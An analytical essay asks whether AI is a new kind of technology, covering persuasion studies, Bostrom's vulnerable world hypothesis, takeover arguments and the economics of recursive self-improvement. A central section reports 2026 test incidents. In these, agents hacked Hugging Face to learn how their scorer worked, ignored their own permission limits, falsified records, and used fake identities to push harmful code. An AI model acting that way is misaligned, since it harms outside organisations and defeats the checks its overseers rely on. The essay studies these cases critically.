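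The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a text conversation with an AI system or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes with paid participants, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention.

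These results support a difference in degree. The printing press also let one person put far more arguments in front of far more people, but readers couldn't get answers to their objections from a pamphlet. A human canvasser can answer objections, but only in one conversation at a time, while AI can do so in many at once.

Who gains from AI persuasion depends on who has access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich companies, campaigns and states could use the best systems to increase their influence, but that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones. Even if everyone had equal access, AI companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. Newspaper owners have long had similar power over their own pages, but an AI company could have it over the arguments of both sides in the same election.

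### A criterion that names no technology

Even if these dangers are old, we can still ask which technologies make them severe enough to need special treatment. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis offers one way to answer without mentioning AI. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at making governments cooperate. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

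Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this, and names each after an imaginary case:

- *Easy nukes.* The technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few malicious people are enough. In his example, anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons don't qualify, because the material for them is so hard to produce, but a simple method of making a deadly and contagious disease would.
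- *Safe first strike.* Powerful states or companies can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do it. Nuclear weapons would qualify if either side could destroy all of the other's missiles in one attack.
- *Worse global warming.* Very many people each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that burning fossil fuels warms the world by 15 or 20 degrees. Steam engines, cars and power stations would all qualify in such a world.
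- *Surprising strangelets.* The technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause a catastrophe by accident even though they are cautious and cooperate well. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into a strange form and destroys the planet, which physicists consider almost impossible.

This criterion separates technologies much better than "very important" does. It excludes the telegraph and the computer, at least by themselves, and includes some technologies with little economic importance. It also suggests different remedies for different cases. Restricting access to materials helps against a lone attacker but does nothing about a government with an incentive to strike first.

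The criterion is weaker when people apply it in advance, because hidden risks are by definition unforeseen. Nobody in 1780 could have known how sensitive the climate was to coal smoke. Expert calculation helps but can fail badly. Scientists predicted that an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's ingredients would not contribute to the explosion.

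The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was sceptical of the common claim that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage, and said he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything similar. He also worried that reasoning from extreme and very unlikely cases leads to bad policy, as it does in law. The lack of a trend so far is only weak evidence against an imminent "easy nukes" case, since one discovery could be enough. Repeated laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues would start to provide the data Hanson wanted.

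### Is AI dangerous itself, or does it help people make dangerous things?

One danger from AI fits Bostrom's scheme directly. He suggests that companies or countries racing to build superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. This belongs with "safe first strike", because the incentives push careful people to risk everyone's lives. But the risk comes from a system that does things its makers never intended, so not every powerful technology would bring this danger.

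In the cases of disease and nuclear war, AI makes another technology more dangerous. The general version of this argument, which AI Impacts calls the argument from "catastrophic tools", is that AI will speed up the development of harmful technologies and give more people access to them. AI Impacts lists two replies. People may develop a catastrophic technology without ever using it, and technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI. Another possible reply is that computers and scientific education have also sped up the development of weapons.

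The distinction affects which technology to steer. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody can buy a machine and make it at home. Such a rule would obstruct an attacker who had learned from AI, a textbook or a university course, without restricting people who use AI for other things. If AI makes only one or two technologies much more dangerous, rules like this are probably better than rules about AI. If it makes dozens much more dangerous, including some that nobody has thought of yet, guarding each one separately becomes impractical, and rules about AI make more sense.

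Neither approach works well against a government that uses AI to control its own people, because that government writes the rules. Bostrom's general protection against "easy nukes" could make this danger worse. It would require watching everyone closely enough to stop almost any attack in time, and AI would be an obvious tool for that. He admits that this risks creating "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system.

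## Does AI's ability to act on its own set it apart?

Many AI safety researchers worry more about AI systems doing things nobody asked them to do than about dangers that begin with people, such as misuse, war and repression. Unlike a steam engine or a power grid, which can fail but doesn't pursue a goal, an AI agent pursues one, at least in a thin sense. Once people give it a task, it works through many steps without them, choosing what to try next and looking for another way when something blocks it. If anything makes AI different in kind from earlier general-purpose technologies, it is probably this ability to pursue a goal on its own.

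### From pursuing goals to taking control

AI Impacts lists two arguments that depend on this property. One is the second species argument, which Ngo had used as the strong version of the argument from large impacts:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. If another "species" appears with better abilities than humans, it will dominate humans in the same way.
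3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The argument from competent misaligned agents says more about how this could happen:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People won't work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
3. People will build or select the systems to be highly competent, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
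4. Therefore AI systems will mostly control the future, and will direct it in ways that are bad for humans.

The premise about incompatible goals needs explaining, since developers decide what to train a system to do. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes two ways in which training can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score, and is repeatedly adjusted to make high scores more likely. First, the score may reward the wrong thing. One system earned points along the course in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Second, a system may learn a habit that makes sense only in training. Another system learned to gather apples and pick up shields against monsters, and it kept wasting effort on shields in places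 that had no monsters.

Anyone watching these games could see the mistake. The worry is that in more capable systems, such a mistake might show up only after people have started to rely on them.

The usual reason for expecting an AI system with a slightly wrong goal to seek power is "instrumental convergence", the claim that money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or rent computers. A second claim, the "orthogonality thesis", is that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make a system care about people. Neither claim requires AI to be conscious or to have humanlike desires, because a goal can be just an outcome that the system keeps steering towards.

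Philosophers dispute both claims. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also examine its goals, and might give up bad ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened whole populations without examining their goals in this way. Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, because a system might not be able to control the goals of its improved successor.

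Ben Goertzel's objection is harder to answer. He argues that training, technical limits and human intentions will shape the goals of real systems, so we may learn little about those goals from a claim about most possible goals, even if it is true. Eric Drexler questions whether people will build agents at all, since he thinks very capable systems can do without goals in the relevant sense. Perhaps they can, but AI companies have built agents anyway, because a system that can pursue a long task by itself is useful.

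### Corporations, elephants and everyday software

Corporations also seem to fit the argument about misaligned agents, yet they have not taken control of the future. They are mostly evidence against the third premise, because a corporation can be highly competent and do terrible harm without gaining enough power to overrule everyone else. In 1984, for example, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

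One reply is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a court can send a director to prison. In the discussion below the AI Impacts list, someone asked whether the methods that keep corporations in check would also work on AI. A commenter who had defended the comparison doubted it, because governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford teams of accountants to look for gaps in the rules, and an AI system could apply far more intelligence to the search. The corporate example therefore shows that people can, with difficulty, restrain some powerful agents made of other people, which leaves the third premise uncertain for AI.

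AI Impacts challenges the first premise of the second species argument by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets each generation start with what earlier ones learned. If so, a brilliant machine working alone would not automatically dominate. But AI systems can also store what they learn and pass it to each other, so the argument may apply to them just as well after this correction.

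AI Impacts also notes that powerful countries have ruled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is an objection only to the inference from domination to extinction, not to any of the premises. It isn't very reassuring, because colonial rulers were human and usually depended on the labour of the people they ruled.

A third argument, about inferiority, is that AI will become much better than humans at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to it and lose control of the future, which will probably go badly for them. Software is a counterexample to the step from handing over decisions to losing control. People already rely on software that is far better than they are at particular jobs. A bank's computers, for example, decide in an instant whether to approve a payment, and nobody thinks that the bank has lost control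 to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by setting limits that it stays within. That works for software such as a route planner, which doesn't look for another way to get the car onto a motorway when the driver ignores its suggestion. But an AI agent may not stay within its limits when they prevent it from reaching its goal.

### Using a technology before understanding it

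People may find it harder to keep an AI system within limits because they don't fully know how it works. AI Impacts sets out this argument too:

1. So far, people have developed technology mostly by understanding the mechanisms involved.
2. Developers make AI systems by adjusting an initially random system again and again until it behaves as they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms it ends up using.
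3. Systems that people don't understand are more likely to have unwanted effects.
4. If such a system is powerful, the unwanted effects may be catastrophic.

Living things are a good counterexample to the first premise. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed in the 1850s that living cells cause fermentation, and farmers bred cattle and dogs without knowing about genes. So AI is less unusual than the argument implies. But these examples don't refute the other premises, and the argument hardly depends on the first one, because things people don't understand may still surprise them, even if people have always used such things.

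Earlier technologies have sometimes acted on their own too. In 1957, 26 swarms of African honeybees escaped from an apiary in Brazil, where a geneticist was trying to breed a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. Their aggressive descendants spread through much of the Americas and reached Texas in 1990. This is fairly close to the AI case, because the bees acted by themselves and nobody could call them back. It also illustrates the other objection on the AI Impacts list, that unexpected behaviour need not be harmful enough to threaten humanity. The bees have killed hundreds of people, but they don't threaten humanity. Opacity is a reason to treat AI differently only when the opaque system is also very capable.

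Opacity is also a matter of degree. One commenter on the list called "black box" a mischaracterisation, partly because researchers are making progress in understanding what happens inside models. Unlike yeast and bees, today's agents also write out reasoning before they act. This text is not the mechanism that produces their actions, and it may mislead, but in 2026 investigators got most of what they knew about why agents had broken the rules from it.

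### What AI agents did during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that tests of AI agents' hacking abilities had gone wrong. In the largest incident, in July, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

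OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The task was to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual filters against hacking.

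Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible: the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents that had concluded their task was impossible began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out the correct answers, but they had also read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

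They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and counted every reason that each agent gave:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the scorer worked, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
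| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

An AI system did the counting, and METR did not have time to check its work carefully.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside what they were allowed to do, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among the few exceptions, one agent decided to stay out because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

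Most of the deception was aimed at machines. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all from small experiments, agents falsified records to fool the scorer. METR found little sign that agents tried to deceive people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, cites harmful code with a misleading description as typical of the worst cases in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

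OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the test environment. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic uses for the public versions.

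The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026. The harmful code it released ran on 15 real systems.
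- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task.) Anthropic says that when a model knowingly attacked a real system, the model assumed this was part of the challenge. But it also reports that Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of its four runs. The other two look more like a failure of the model.

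The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests at the end of July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

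AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task and that deception "emerged as a by-product". In some runs, a faulty prompt made it look as though no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents did the same in other runs when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

### A new property, or a failure of containment?

All this could be a familiar kind of engineering failure. Testers gave agents impossible tasks, left internet connections open, switched off filters and didn't watch closely enough. Each mistake has a routine fix. The agents had also been assigned hacking tasks, so their hacking isn't very surprising. Software escaped its makers' control long before AI agents existed. In 1988 a program written by a student, Robert Morris, spread to thousands of computers and disrupted many of them, which he had not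 intended. A commenter on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence thought the problem might simply be that the system was "trying very hard to complete the task".

This explains how the agents reached the outside world better than it explains what they did there. The OpenAI agents looked for a way through, divided up the work, changed their plans when something blocked them, and continued after writing that they had no permission. Morris's program did only what he had written, including his mistakes. An engineer designing a boiler has to allow for high pressure, but not for the boiler adapting to safety inspections. No earlier general-purpose technology could adapt like this, and fixing every mistake on the list would not remove that ability.

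The argument about misaligned agents requires only that a system's goal conflict with what people want. Passing a test by any available means is such a goal if people want the system to pass within the rules. So it also matters little that the models, like the boat that went in circles, had no goals of their own.

The evidence fits some of the theory behind that argument better than the rest. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample joined the attack partly to obtain infrastructure or credentials, much as instrumental convergence predicts. On a simple reading, instrumental convergence also predicts that agents will protect themselves, but other agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, because the results might help the group. The theory can be made to fit this behaviour, since many of these agents had already concluded that their own chances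 were gone. But if every result can be made to fit, the claim is open to AgentMa's charge that it is self-sealing.

The incident also bears on the idea that humans owe their dominance to culture. One agent left detailed notes for another that had the same task and more time, and the second agent then assigned work to many others. METR thinks that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, though, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. The incident shows that AI agents can build on each other's work, but these agents were far from the superior species that the second species argument requires.

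The evidence has weaknesses that affect both interpretations. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read. The team relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse most of the transcripts, and can't rule out that these copies misled it. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says any removals important to the conclusions were noted. Anthropic was judging its own product. AISI doesn't know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

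METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to ask whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The answers would do more to settle the disagreement than another incident would. If removing one badly designed reward solves the problem, the behaviour was an ordinary defect. If the behaviour returns whenever developers train agents to persist at long tasks, it is tied to what makes the technology useful and is much harder to remove.

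For now, the containment reading seems right about how much damage these agents could do, but they seem to be more than just another leak. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot", which is a reasonable description because the harm was limited and the behaviour was new.

### How well does this work as a criterion?

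A criterion based on these incidents should be narrower than "AI pursues goals". It should be that a system can carry out a task by routes its operators neither chose nor authorised. This does well on the first of the three tests, separating technologies. It excludes steam engines, power grids, telephones and most software. It includes corporations and some animals, but some special rules apply to those too. Company directors have special legal duties, and many places require a licence to keep a tiger. The criterion also separates some AI systems from others, since it covers an agent that can use the internet for days at a time but not a program that sorts photographs.

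Checking it before harm occurs is possible but has proved awkward. Developers and governments run these tests to find dangerous abilities early. The tests did find them, but they also caused the incidents. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, and the company found it only in July. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. Ten runs out of 122, with filters off and the internet open, are also weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Bourgon worried that models would recognise a test and behave well, whereas Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test. Both problems make test results harder to interpret.

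The criterion is most useful for finding a remedy. Developers can restrict what an agent can reach, monitor it while it runs, and make sure its task has a permitted solution. They could also give it a way to report problems, since some of the OpenAI agents that thought of alerting someone wrote that they had no way to do so. These measures make sense whether the cause is bad containment or something deeper, but they become less reliable as agents get better at avoiding them. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, such as that of the maintainer who refused the code.

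## Will AI change the world faster than earlier technologies did?

AI could stand out for its speed even if each of its effects has a precedent. American industry took decades to reorganise around electricity, and in that time people trained electricians, wrote safety codes and rebuilt factories. If AI brought changes of that size within a few years, people would have much less time to notice and correct mistakes.

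Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to change the world very quickly.

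Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include ones with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. Narayanan has since compared the likely scale of AI's effects with that of the industrial revolution. They deny only that large effects make AI an exception. Their essay is therefore a detailed version of the objection to the argument from large impacts.

### Why new technologies spread slowly

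Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process through which use grows, which may require new laws, new habits and changes in how firms are organised. Methods can improve quickly while the later stages take decades.

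Innovation is slow where mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a computer program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in more places and so collects more data for the next version. But progress took over two decades, because companies could not safely put large numbers of cars on the road while the software drove badly.

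Tests can also miss serious flaws. The software company Epic made a tool to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was using diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Many people can adopt a product but use it very little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly reports, based on figures from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users had been using its more capable reasoning models on any given day.

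The best-known example of slow diffusion is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his New York station in 1882. Owners had built their factories around one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many replaced the engine with an electric power source but kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they wanted it, so they could arrange machines in the order of production. That required new buildings, new ways of training and hiring workers, and many years of experiment.

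Most offices don't need new wiring or buildings to use AI, so some of this delay may not recur. But the slowest part was working out how to reorganise the factory, and firms may have to do something similar for AI. One case can't show how long that will take. *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird*, an article in Prospect (2025), objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. If so, careful firms have a reason to adopt AI even more slowly, and the risk is greater for firms that aren't careful.

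Narayanan applied the same reasoning to programmers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

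He also thinks AI agents are still too unreliable for many jobs. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy may succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A firm can safely give a consistent agent the tasks it is good at, but has to check everything an unpredictable one does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

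### Who has to adopt AI first?

The main reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that hospitals and courts are the most cautious adopters and that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can just ask a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

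These figures count users rather than hours of use, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor also found in the figure for American adults. A doctor who checks one treatment plan a month with AI counts as much as one who checks them all. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is a fair point, but it leaves both sides without a good measure of how much AI has changed medicine or law.

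The group's better argument is about adoption by the AI companies themselves, which matter most in its scenario, followed by governments and armed forces. It doesn't depend on doctors or lawyers adopting AI quickly. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and can use a new model for research as soon as it works. Electrification was slow because many factory owners had to change how they worked, whereas a feedback loop inside a few laboratories doesn't depend on anyone else changing.

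Narayanan and Kapoor answer that benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside a laboratory isn't directly relevant. The attack on Hugging Face counts against their claim about risks, because it came from agents in a test, not from a product in use. Their claim about benefits is more convincing, because a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly a laboratory designs it.

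The two sides also disagree about whether AI must always learn slowly from the real world. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because current systems need far more data than people do, and research could fix that. The argument is stronger for driving than for medicine. A drug trial takes years partly because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients, and a system that learned more from each patient would still have to wait.

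### A joint statement

In November 2025 the two sides published a list of things they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. (*AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI rapidly takes over research.) Both sides agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI". They define this as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, and faster and more cheaply.

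They also agreed that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think building it requires long experience of the real world that can't be gained in a laboratory. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than they had thought in April.

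So they disagree mostly about whether a laboratory can get there by automating its own research. Both sides expect only a modest speed-up while AI can do just part of the work, because the work people still have to do will limit the pace of research. They also expected AI in this period to be mostly a tool, unable to work by itself for long. That expectation has held up poorly, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked by themselves for days.

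Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what would prove them wrong. In the O'Reilly article, Narayanan says that recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) would not be an exception to the usual slow pattern. The joint statement quotes a later admission that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if it happens. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He still doubted that anything achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everybody out of work.

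### When does the loop sustain itself?

Computers already help engineers design better computers, so a technology that helps improve itself is not new. In a note for METR (2026), two economists complain that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any such feedback, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human help. The useful question is how strong the feedback is.

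*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which the two economists co-wrote, presents an economic model that gives a condition for this. The paper begins with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods let a company train an equally capable AI model with half the computing power. Higher efficiency lets the company train a more capable model, which helps researchers improve efficiency further.

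They define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Improvements normally get harder to find as a field advances, so the feedback has to be strong enough to make up for that. Economists have found that it isn't strong enough in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where progress has stayed steady only because firms kept expanding their research.

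For AI, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition to a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, efficiency has tripled each year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

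The *gain in capability from efficiency* is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Nobody has measured the *gain in research effort per unit of capability* well, but the other two numbers show how large it would have to be for progress to sustain itself. At the usual pace, a year's progress adds about seven points to the index, and research effort has to triple to keep that pace up. If those seven points tripled research effort by themselves, the company could stop hiring researchers and buying chips without slowing down. For that to happen, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. (Percentages per point are on the model's logarithmic scale. With ordinary compounding, 15 per cent is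 about 17.) If the gain were above this threshold, progress would speed up on its own.

### Is AI above the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. In early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all, and one influential study found that it made them slower. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength required to reach the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise roughly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach it.

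Even 9 per cent is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point. Research needs computers as well as people, so speeding up the people raises total effort by a smaller proportion.

The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. Putting other published estimates into the same formula, with research effort still tripling each year, gives these thresholds:

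| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | The main stage of training, for the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | The main stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent and the loop already sustains itself. That result requires both a very generous figure for productivity and the fastest estimate of progress, so AI is probably still below the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than the model assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal use of coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown faster, each unit of it produces less, and the threshold is higher.

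The average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. Each of the last six would then be worth about 17 per cent, above the main threshold. This timing is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

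Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful, but doesn't show how strong the loop is. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code may not lead to more discoveries. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. All of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products.

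Forecasts differ as much as the estimates do. In August 2025 METR published a survey on whether the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) at 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since a system could build its successor without speeding up progress very much.

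*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. It would be a mistake to look only for sudden progress, because the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

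### What could stop the loop?

Passing the threshold once doesn't mean staying above it. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of a company's computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a hundred. The other step still needs as much as before, so the total falls only by about half. Even eliminating the improved step would then save little more. Some methods also have a limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its speed by using the chip better.

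Another possible limit is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and according to one estimate 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A thousand automated researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Some methods also help only in very large models, so discovering them might achieve little until a company could afford a larger training run.

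New chips and data centres take longer to build than software. Data centres also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Data may run short too, although AI might help to produce more of it.

METR's note says that the evidence for any one of these limits isn't overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration is still possible. This seems reasonable, because each limit can slow the loop without stopping it, and nobody knows how many of them would take effect at once.

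AI research could also speed up even if most of the economy doesn't. AI has been improving fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with most other work. The loop needs only the narrow ones. They think an acceleration limited to fields like software and mathematics is more likely in the near term than a general one.

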